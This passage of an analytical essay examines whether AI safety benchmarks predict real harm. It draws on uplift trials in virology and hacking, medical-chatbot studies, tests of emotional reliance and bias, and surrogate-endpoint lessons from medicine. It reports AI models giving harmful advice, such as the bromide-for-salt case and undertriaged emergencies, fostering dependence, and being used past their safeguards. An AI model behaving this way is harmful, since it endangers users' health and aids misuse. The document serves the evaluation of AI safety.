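Every group overestimated success rates both with and without AI. Benchmarks can explain only part of this, because the forecasts were also too high for people who had no AI. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, perhaps because experts forget how hard a task is for a beginner. Yet they expected models to multiply the success rate by about 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4, while the superforecasters expected it to double. There were only 17 virologists, so the close match may be luck.

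Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. If a future trial found that 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate would be 0.7%, so they thought a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would go with roughly a doubling of the risk. This is informed guesswork, but it is one of the few attempts to quantify the link between what people can do and how much harm results.

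### Why was uplift so much larger on a computer?

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested a similar generation of models and found large uplift. Their participants answered questions and wrote code instead of working in a laboratory. Ten people without a scientific background worked through many short questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds typically completed one longer programming task each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, which came from eight sets of biology problems.

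The headline result is that novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), where odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose roughly three-and-a-half-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models. Experts with the internet scored 22.2%, although they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

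Zhang and colleagues measured uplift with benchmark questions, so their study doesn't provide independent evidence that better answers lead to better laboratory work. If a model beats most virologists on a test, a novice who copies the model's answers on that test will also do well. This limits how far the study can confirm what the benchmarks had suggested, even though it appears to support it and the laboratory trial appears to contradict it. The study does show that ordinary people can get useful answers out of the models and recognise enough of them as correct.

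Participants would often have scored higher by copying a model's answers. On a test of molecular biology, novices with models scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, although a few participants had found some of the questions online.

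The uplift also disappeared on one long virology task, where people scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues had given participants the paper the task was based on, and they suspect that this removed the part of the work that models help with most. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable. Still, it suggests that models may add little once a novice has found the right source, so estimates of uplift depend on how well the control group can search.

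In a finding that bears directly on refusal benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. They conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered dangerous use, but this goes too far. Participants were answering test questions, many of which a model might reasonably treat as ordinary biology, and those who didn't mention refusals may never have asked anything that should trigger one. The finding does show that a model can refuse openly dangerous requests and still help a great deal with the knowledge behind them.

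### Why did expert-level answers help so little in the laboratory?

One popular explanation, that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge (the practical skill people learn by doing or watching), can't be complete. It fits the fact that both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But cell culture, which was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, had an unexpectedly high success rate. More than half of the control group managed it without a teacher, and it was also the task with the clearest sign that AI helped.

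Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, found a different problem when they reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks in November 2026. They concentrated on molecular cloning. Before starting this task's laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and the right method for joining them. Both choices can be made at a computer, where one would expect an AI model to help most.

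The original analysis counted people as having chosen correctly if the materials they requested included the right pieces. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. The table shows how the recount changed the results for the 77 people with models.

| | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Ready to succeed in the laboratory | 56 | 29 |
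| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those who were ready | 21% | 41% |

In the original count, nearly everyone got past the computer-based step and most then failed in the laboratory. In the recount, 27 people used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and four used the wrong method, so about half could not have succeeded whatever their manual skill. The models had often given them incorrect advice.

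The 41% may be too high for everyone, because people who choose the right materials may also be more careful in the laboratory. The recount also covers only people with models, so we can't tell whether people with the internet alone chose better or worse. But the figures weaken the argument that text-based help must fail because the real barrier is manual skill. A model that gave correct advice could have brought another 31 people to the stage where manual skill mattered.

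This result counts against the benchmarks. Active Site had selected the models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and on tests of laboratory protocols and cloning problems, yet the same models frequently suggested the wrong sequences and materials for a cloning task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of 2025 performed poorly on badly written questions. Experts write the benchmark questions, using the correct terms and including the relevant facts. A novice may leave out a crucial detail and can't tell that the answer is wrong. Part of the gap between the benchmark scores and the trial results therefore arose in the conversation with the model, before any laboratory work began.

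Participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded an image, though a photograph of cells could help a model to diagnose a problem, and some hardly used the models. If this were the main problem, people who used the models more should have done better, but Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between usage and success at cell culture. But the estimate is imprecise, and too few people succeeded at the other tasks to check them. Using a model a lot is also different from using it well, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

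Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI models became less convinced that the models helped them, while participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Would-be criminals who have not yet tried using AI may share the second group's optimism.

Finally, models may have had a real effect that the trial was too small to detect. Active Site had expected nearly 19% of the control group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Five people in the control group succeeded, so at least 13 people with models (17%) would have had to succeed for the main result to be significant. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that there was probably no large effect, and that models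 showed signs of modest help with individual tasks. That is a fair reading of the trial, which did not show that AI gives novices no help in the laboratory.

These explanations are compatible, because small numbers explain why the main result is inconclusive and wrong advice explains much of the failure at cloning. If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, the result is weak evidence about later models that give better advice. If manual skill was the main barrier, the result should hold for longer.

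Refusal scores are also harder to interpret when a model gives wrong advice. Zhang and colleagues argue that a plausible but false answer can hinder a dangerous user more than a refusal does, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere, while one who is misled pursues an approach that won't work. A refusal benchmark would normally count the false answer as a failure, unless its judge could recognise the error. So a model that rarely refuses may provide little help if it is often wrong, and may become more dangerous as its knowledge improves, even if its refusal rate stays the same.

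### Does the 2025 result still hold?

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues think that future trials could find more uplift because models from 2026 give better advice. This is plausible, but their evidence is about the models' answers, and as the laboratory trial illustrates, better answers don't guarantee better results.

Newer benchmarks come closer to real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data, as it would to help a novice whose cells are dying. OpenAI built the benchmark because older tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of everyday lab work.

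In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) also tested whether models could decide what to do after an experiment. They gave models the records of 20 real projects up to a decision and asked for the next step. They then compared each answer with the laboratory's decision, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The models interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

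That last detail matters for novices, who don't know that a hint is needed, whereas an expert can supply it without noticing. However, the projects came from drug discovery and genomics, where even professionals are often unsure of the right next step. Copying a known procedure requires fewer decisions about what to do next, so a score of 41% may understate how much current models could help with the tasks in the Active Site trial. Each model also attempted each task only once, and with 20 tasks the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 34% to 48%.

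The July 2026 study by Gupta and colleagues provides more recent evidence from people, although only from written plans. It also allows a direct comparison between the quality of a model's help and the resulting uplift. Experts rated how often the instructions in plans made with the model reached the level of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. The table compares these ratings with the verdicts on material uplift.

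| Domain | Plans with expert-level instruction | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |

The chemical and radiological plans received almost the same share of expert-level ratings, but only the radiological plans passed the test for material uplift. When people revised the chemical plans with the model, the practical, non-scientific parts improved but the science did not. One possible reason is that good chemical instructions are easier to find without a model, which a benchmark of the model's answers can't measure.

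Four domains are too few to establish how well expert-level ratings predict uplift in general. The verdicts are also yes-or-no, so a domain just below the threshold counts the same as one with no uplift. But the comparison is enough to show that "the model gives expert-level instruction" and "the model makes novices more capable" are separate claims. Amazon also distinguishes between them in its thresholds. The model passed the threshold for expert-level instruction in all four domains, and Gupta and colleagues regard such instruction as a baseline ability that can't be used to distinguish one domain's risk from another's.

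Any repeat of the laboratory trial will need to be larger. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of people with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. A trial of the original size couldn't distinguish either figure from the control group's 6.6%. It would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%. Easier tasks or more time in the laboratory would also help by raising the number of successes.

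In its account of the trial, METR proposes running such studies about twice a year and using the results to check benchmarks, which developers would continue to run on every model in between. Money may be less of an obstacle than time and staff. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, while two leading biology benchmarks cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and new models often beat a benchmark within months. But four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. METR also notes that the plan works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after a worrying result, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model's weights.

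A trial would have to assign people to models with different scores to check a benchmark properly. In both the Active Site trial and the Scale AI study, participants could choose among several models, so neither study can show whether a higher-scoring model helps people more. According to METR, adding another model to a trial is fairly easy once the participants are in place, because most of the costs are fixed. With, say, five models and a clear difference in uplift between them, researchers could start to estimate the weights needed to predict uplift from benchmark scores.

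### What happened with hacking?

The largest cybersecurity trial had a similar result to the laboratory trial, but the result became outdated much faster. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial for the UK's AISI to measure how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted a range of hacking challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that people struggled even with AI and that the uplift was not statistically significant. On the harder challenges, almost nobody with AI succeeded.

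Benchmarks, by contrast, showed models improving rapidly at hacking. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the longest task a model can complete alone with 80% reliability. In November 2025, in the middle of the trial, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Anyone who had taken this progress as a sign that novices were progressing too would have been wrong at the time. The trial can't refute AISI's estimates, though, because they didn't include a forecast of its results.

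That reader would have been closer to the truth a few months later. In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues compared AI agents with human performance and concluded that April 2026 AI made hacking abilities much more widely available than 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise. The important change was probably that agents run the commands and read the error messages themselves. A novice using a chatbot has to understand each suggestion, carry it out and report back when it fails, and can go wrong at every step.

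A benchmark of what a model can do alone should therefore predict uplift better as people hand more of the task to the model. Hacking happens entirely on a computer, so a user may soon contribute little beyond choosing the target. The attacks of autumn 2026, in which criminals ran agents on cheap models, fit this pattern. Laboratory work still requires either a person to handle the materials or expensive automated equipment, so a score for the model alone leaves out more of what determines success. This suggests that trials with chatbots will become outdated especially quickly in cybersecurity.

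AI doesn't necessarily help beginners most, though. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a three-day hacking contest with 36 challenges, organised by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 didn't. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while the results for less skilled teams were weaker. Teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those that did may have differed from the others in skill or effort, and the contest is weaker evidence of cause and effect than RAND's trial. But the pattern is plausible, because a skilled team can notice when an agent is pursuing a dead end.

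If that pattern is real, studies of novices may miss the largest increase in danger. An agent that adds 5 percentage points to a beginner's chance of success and 20 points to an expert's would look almost harmless in a trial of beginners. Experts are rarer, but they are more likely to complete an attack. METR makes the same point about biology, noting that the Active Site trial provides no direct evidence on whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons. A study of such teams would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no established procedure against which to judge their success.

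## Do benchmarks predict harm to ordinary users?

People can also be harmed by their own use of a model, for instance when they follow bad medical advice, or by decisions that others make with one. These harms are easier to study than deliberate misuse because researchers can often give volunteers the real task instead of a stand-in, and bad outcomes are common enough to count. Suppose 40% of people misjudge how urgently they need a doctor without a chatbot, and 50% do with one. A trial would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, roughly half as many as it would need to detect a rise in the success rate on a criminal task from 1% to 3%.

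### Do medical exam scores carry over to patients?

Language models do very well on medical exam questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that current reasoning models match human experts on two medical benchmarks. It covers 14 models and 3,076 questions, and even the smallest model, MedGemma 4B, answered 78.1% correctly.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a randomised study of 1,298 participants by Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, tested whether ordinary people can use language models' medical knowledge. According to the summary in *MedRoundsQA* (2026), the models identified the condition in 94.9% of medical scenarios when tested alone, but participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. These figures don't show whether the models left people better or worse off, because neither measures how well people do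 without a model.

A simple calculation suggests why a model's own score can predict so little. The person has to describe the symptoms well enough, the model has to name the right condition, and the person has to accept that answer:

P(right condition) = P(good description) × P(model is right) × P(person accepts the answer)

If the model is right 94.9% of the time and the total success rate is 34.5%, the two human steps together succeed about 36% of the time, as they would if each succeeded 60% of the time. A model that was right 99% of the time would raise the total only to 36%, while getting everyone to describe their symptoms well would raise it to 57%. The even split between the human steps is invented, and the formula ignores people who work out the condition without the model's help.

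In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) attribute the fall in Bean's study largely to people without medical training giving the models incomplete or misleading information. Their own experiment at Google supports this explanation. Between June 2025 and April 2026, they randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five AI agents built on Gemini. One agent let users decide what to mention. The other four asked follow-up questions to draw out more information, and were about 28% more accurate on average. The agents differed in their instructions, so an exam score for the underlying model could not have predicted this gap.

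An answer counted as accurate if the right diagnosis was among the agent's top five. Breda and colleagues checked this against the diagnoses that 1,228 participants (9%) reported receiving from a health professional, and those reports may contain errors. The agents' lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, but the doctors could not ask questions of their own. Most importantly for harm, every participant used AI, and the accuracy of a list doesn't show what people did after reading it.

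A second Google trial tested whether AI could help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain chatbot with an agent that followed a structured series of steps, using the same model for both. Users reported feeling prepared in 73.8% of survey responses for the agent and 57.0% for the plain chatbot. But the analysis included only 802 of the 5,960 people who entered the trial, mostly because the rest never started or didn't discuss their health. The researchers kept 46% of the conversations with the agent and only 37% of those with the plain chatbot, so the two groups may no longer have been alike.

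Doctors also rated a sample of the conversations, and their ratings did not correlate significantly with the patients' own. An expert-graded benchmark may therefore miss whether patients find a conversation useful. However, Tan and colleagues tested for a correlation above 0.3 and could have missed a weaker one.

Neither Google study had a group without AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial that did. The 34 students with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the 34 without one. For a case of a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right, compared with none of those without one.

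The students were about four years into their training, so they probably knew which symptoms to mention and could judge whether an answer made sense. This fits the idea that the human steps caused most of the loss in Bean's study, although the two studies used different cases and possibly different models. A model with a high exam score may help a medical student far more than it helps a patient.

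Evidence from clinics is still limited. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which doctors watched every conversation. They never had to stop one on the preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. By the rule of three, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. The study also had no comparison group, and patients at home have no doctor watching.

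### What happens after bad medical advice?

Bad advice about whether to seek care can clearly harm people, since someone having a heart attack may stay at home. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have handled at home.

*PatientAgentBench* (2026) reports better results, with the four best models giving adequate advice about the level of care in 76% to 88% of conversations with simulated patients. The two tests used different cases, systems and standards, so both results could be right. Another reason for caution is that the format of a test affects how often a model appears to fail, as *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports.

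Simulated patients reveal only some of the problems that arise with real ones. In MedRoundsQA, an AI acting as a doctor questions a simulated patient and then gives a diagnosis. On 60 difficult cases, the models got about 27% right, while trainee doctors using the same interface got 48%. Because the conversation ends with the diagnosis, this format tests whether a model can draw out the relevant symptoms, but not whether a patient understands the diagnosis or acts on it.

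Few studies have followed users far enough to measure harm. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* concludes that the evidence on whether people follow chatbots' advice rests largely on what they say they intend to do. In one experiment, reviewers accepted only 31% of ChatGPT's 94 answers as correct, but *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* notes that the experiment did not measure how often anyone received a wrong diagnosis or delayed treatment.

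Individual cases show that bad advice can do serious harm. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride. He ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

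The advice plausibly contributed to the harm in this case, but one case can't show how often such harm occurs. The man had also studied nutrition and decided to experiment on himself, so he might have found the idea elsewhere. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake. A benchmark that included this question would now show an improvement, but future patients will probably ask different questions.

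### Do tests of emotional reliance match what happens to users?

Models get mixed scores on tests of how they treat vulnerable users. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. ImpactBench, a project led by the MIT Media Lab, combines measures from 26 benchmarks. A model passes a positive measure by showing a helpful behaviour and a negative one by avoiding a harmful behaviour. The table shows the average pass rates for three of the benchmarks.

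| Benchmark | Showed helpful behaviour | Avoided harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional Dependence | 62.8% | 35.0% |
| VERA-MH, on suicide risk | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Mental Health Refusal and Responsiveness | 83.6% | 52.6% |

The harmful behaviours in the Emotional Dependence test include using pet names, expressing longing and undermining the user's other relationships. If such behaviour makes people dependent, daily chatbot users should show signs of dependence.

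In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. After the first week, emotional dependence averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. This doesn't contradict the benchmark, because the study used an older model and most participants used it only briefly each day.

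Of the options the study tested, the engaging voice was closest to what the Emotional Dependence test penalises, since its instructions made ChatGPT more responsive and expressive. Yet people who used it ended up less dependent than people who used text (coefficient −0.11). A benchmark that treated all emotional warmth as a risk would have predicted the opposite.

This result calls for some caution because an expressive voice differs from a chatbot that claims to miss the user, and because the advantage of voice faded among people who used it more. Fang and colleagues also adjusted for the time people spent with the chatbot, which the voice affected (6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text). Adjusting for something the treatment changes can bias a comparison, even in a randomised trial.

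In Fang and colleagues' study, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, saw other people less and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But the researchers did not randomise the amount of use. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and therefore talked to ChatGPT more. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use the chatbot more or less.

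Across all participants, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly. The study had no group without a chatbot, so these changes could have come from holidays or the time of year, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

A trial by Heinz and colleagues compared chatbot users with people on a waiting list. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) reports that the users' symptoms improved more. The comparison makes this better evidence of cause and effect, and the trial measured health rather than a chatbot's answers. However, people on a waiting list know they aren't receiving help, so some of the benefit may have come from expectations or attention. The result is also weak evidence about general-purpose chatbots, which may respond very differently to someone in distress.

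Developers can count conversations that contain signs of distress, but this count mostly shows how many distressed people use the product. Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's users mention suicidal thoughts in a given week. The chatbot may have made some of them worse, or they may have turned to it because they were already unwell. If a new version responded more kindly, more people might confide in it, raising the rate even if fewer came to harm. These rates are more useful when developers also report how the model responded and follow up with the users.

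Lawsuits against chatbot companies by relatives of people who died provide a different kind of evidence, because a court may be able to examine months of conversations. These records can show what a short test would miss. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues note that several widely reported cases of harm developed over many interactions, not from a single answer. A court can also hear evidence about the person's illness, family and other sources of help, which bears on whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

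Lawsuits can't establish how often chatbots cause deaths, because families sue only in some cases and nobody sues over a death that a chatbot prevented. Population statistics may not be enough either. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. About 10,000 users would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect. If the chatbot increased that total by 1%, 100 more people would die, but the yearly total can easily vary by 100 by chance.

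### Do bias tests predict bias in realistic tasks?

Researchers began to ask whether bias benchmarks predict harm before chatbots were common. Earlier language systems represented each word as a list of numbers. A test called WEAT looked for bias in these numbers, for example by checking whether those for certain occupations were closer to those for "he" than to those for "she". In 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that WEAT scores did not correlate with bias in two applications, one that worked out whom a pronoun refers to and one that detected hate speech.

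Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, asked a similar question about seven newer models. They compared standard tests, which they call "trick tests", with tasks based on realistic use and tangible effects (RUTEd). In one standard test, a model reads a sentence about a physician and a secretary and must work out which of them "he" or "she" refers to. Another measures whether the model is more likely to follow a phrase such as "accountant is" with a male or a female word.

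For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary customers and exercises for people learning English. Each text was about someone in one of 40 occupations, and the researchers generated 30 or 64 texts per occupation for each task. They then used three measures of gender bias:

Neutrality = average of |share male − share female|

Skew = average of (share male − share female)

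Stereotype = average of (share matching the stereotype − share contradicting it)

A model that makes every engineer male and every nurse female gets the worst possible neutrality and stereotype scores, both 1. Yet its skew across the two occupations appears perfect, because the opposite biases cancel out to (1 − 1) / 2 = 0. Lum and colleagues compared standard and realistic tests on the same measure to avoid confusing a change of task with a change of measure.

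The standard tests were no better than chance at identifying the least biased model. Among three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one did best on all three standard measures. When the same measures were applied to three realistic tasks, it did best in only two of the nine comparisons, while a model chosen at random would average three. Google's Flan-PaLM models showed a similar pattern. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a developer can't assume that a model that writes unbiased bedtime stories will also write unbiased customer profiles.

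The nine comparisons used the same three models, so they provide less evidence than nine independent tests would. They are evidence against a strong link between the standard tests and the realistic tasks, but they can't rule out a moderate one. The models are old, the study covers only gender and occupation, and its prompts did not come from real users. Still, the result gives developers little reason to rely on BBQ, whose accuracy score also correlates with reasoning skill. Lum and colleagues point out that few users would ask a model to guess whether an unnamed girl or boy is better at maths.

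Even the realistic tasks don't measure the harm itself. Lum and colleagues measured how often the characters in stories matched stereotypes, but not whether the stories changed which jobs children thought they could do. Harm is easier to check for in some decisions, such as hiring. An employer that uses a model to shortlist applicants could give it identical applications under men's and women's names, then count how many men and women it recommends. If recruiters make the final choice, the employer would also need to count who gets an interview, since recruiters might correct the model's bias or add to it.

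### Do simulated conversations bring a score closer to an outcome?

ImpactBench addresses one weakness of older benchmarks by testing models over several turns. For example, a simulated student might ask a model to choose between a design course and a programming course. If the model suggests weighing the options, the student mentions an approaching deadline and demands a direct answer. An LLM judge then reads the whole conversation and decides whether the model encouraged the student to think independently.

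Archiwaranguprok and colleagues wrote three scenarios for each of 809 measures and adapted each scenario for a teenager and an adult:

809 measures × 3 scenarios × 2 age groups × 10 models = 48,540 conversations

The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for it, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the others. Some failures appeared only under pressure. In one conversation about a job offer, GPT-5.6 Terra first helped the user compare the options. When the user became frustrated, it told them to turn the offer down, then said it had sounded too certain. A single-prompt test would have missed this failure, as would a judge that read only the last reply.

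However, the simulated users had instructions to provoke failures. Experts who reviewed 86 conversations rated the pressure on the model as significant or extreme in 71% of them. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues therefore warn against treating the failure rates as estimates for ordinary use. The persistent pressure may offset some of the realism gained from longer conversations. OpenAI's comparison of hard test prompts with real traffic shows how much failure rates can differ between the two.

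The judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of cases. Chance alone can produce a lot of agreement when there are only two possible verdicts, so the team also reported Cohen's κ, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported κ of 0.667 implies that chance would have produced about 50% agreement, so the judge did much better than guessing. But this check covered only four of the 809 measures. With nine conversations for each, 83.3% agreement would be 30 out of 36, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 92%. On the same four measures, pairs of experts agreed with each other only 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the measure, so the majority verdict is an unreliable standard for some of them.

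Agreement about a verdict also doesn't show that the test measures the right thing. Outside experts considered the example conversations adequate tests in only 20 of 33 assessments, and were unsure about ten more. All ten models failed every negative measure on one benchmark about intruding on users' planning. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say this result needs further auditing because the scoring may be at fault.

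Another possible source of error is that GPT-5.6 Luna was both the judge and one of the ten models tested. It came second on both kinds of measure, behind GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model. Their rankings could reflect better behaviour or the judge's bias towards similar models, so using another company's model as the judge would be a useful check.

Results for single behaviours come from few conversations. The team reports that models were 20 percentage points less likely to offer support without encouraging dependence when the user was a teenager rather than an adult. Each measure used 30 conversations per age group, so the difference is six conversations. For undermining users' other relationships, the gap was 6.7 points, or two conversations.

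ImpactBench's public website presents the scores as an "AI Nutrition Label" with letter grades. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, gets an F for promoting learning. A parent could easily take this to mean that children who use the model learn less. Food labels are useful partly because separate research connects nutrients such as salt to people's health. ImpactBench's grades would need similar research, since Archiwaranguprok and colleagues state that the grades measure behaviour as a proxy and not its effects on users.

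Researchers could begin with a trial that randomly assigns people to models with very different Emotional Dependence scores and measures loneliness and dependence over several months. Fang and colleagues assigned people to different versions of one model, so their study can't show whether a benchmark score predicts these outcomes. Judging by the spread of loneliness in their sample, a new trial would need about 930 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point difference on the four-point loneliness scale. Adjusting for participants' initial loneliness would reduce that number considerably, so about 1,000 people in total might be enough.

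## How did medicine and car safety check test results against deaths and injuries?

Counting the people a product harms can take years, so doctors and car-safety researchers have long used surrogate measures. A surrogate measure is easy to collect and stands in for an outcome that is rare, slow or hard to observe. Blood pressure is a surrogate for strokes, and the forces on a crash-test dummy are a surrogate for drivers' injuries. In AI, safety training is the treatment, the benchmark score is the surrogate, and harm is the outcome.

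### How did drugs that steadied the heart raise the death rate?

Some patients have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors therefore prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saved lives.

Participants had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. Doctors first tried up to three drugs on each patient. By March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 people and suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo. The surrogate measure, extra heartbeats, had therefore already improved in every patient in the main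 trial before the comparison began.

The researchers stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch (1991) reports the total deaths in the final analysis, after an average of 10 months. The table also shows the causes of death.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
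| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients. Most of the extra deaths were from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor who watched only for warning signs would have missed the danger. Without a placebo group, doctors could easily have blamed the deaths on the original heart attacks.

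An AI developer could make the same mistake if it raised a model's refusal rate, saw no increase in minor incidents and concluded that serious harm had not increased either. To repeat CAST's test, the developer would choose a model whose score had risen after safety training, randomly give users the version from before or after that training, and count the harm in each group.

CAST shows that a measure can predict who will die and still be a bad guide to which treatment will save them. It doesn't show that surrogates are useless, or that the drugs it tested are dangerous for everyone. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the result to patients with other heart conditions.

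### What must a surrogate do?

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test for surrogates, which Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the outcome. In simplified notation, Prentice's main criterion is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Under this condition, once we know a patient's result on the surrogate, also knowing their treatment doesn't help us predict the outcome. Prentice's own version uses the rate at which the outcome occurs over time. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and any effect of the treatment on the surrogate must change the average risk of the outcome.

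If the criterion holds, the risk under a given treatment is

P(T | Z) = Σ P(T | S = s) × P(S = s | Z)

where the sum runs over all possible values s of the surrogate. The treatment appears only in the last term, so it can change the risk only by changing the surrogate. If fewer extra heartbeats meant a lower risk of death, a drug that reduced them would have to reduce deaths. In CAST deaths rose, so the drugs must have affected survival in some way that the count of extra beats missed.

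Safety training can fail the criterion in the same way. Suppose a model refuses 80% of requests for help with fraud, however people word them, and 5% of real requests resemble the prompts in a fraud benchmark. The developer trains the model on similar prompts until it refuses 98% of them, but its answers to other requests stay the same:

Refusal rate in use = 0.05 × 98% + 0.95 × 80% = 80.9%

Failures on the benchmark fall by 90%, from 20% to 2%, while failures in use fall by less than 5%, from 20% to 19.1%. This small gain disappears if people reword refused requests. If the training also slightly lowered the model's refusal rate on other wordings, to 78%, its refusal rate in use would fall to 79%, making the model more dangerous despite its better benchmark score.

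A second model that refuses 98% of fraud requests in any wording would get the same score but fail about a tenth as often in use. Someone who knew how each model was trained could predict harm better than someone who knew only the scores, which Prentice's criterion rules out.

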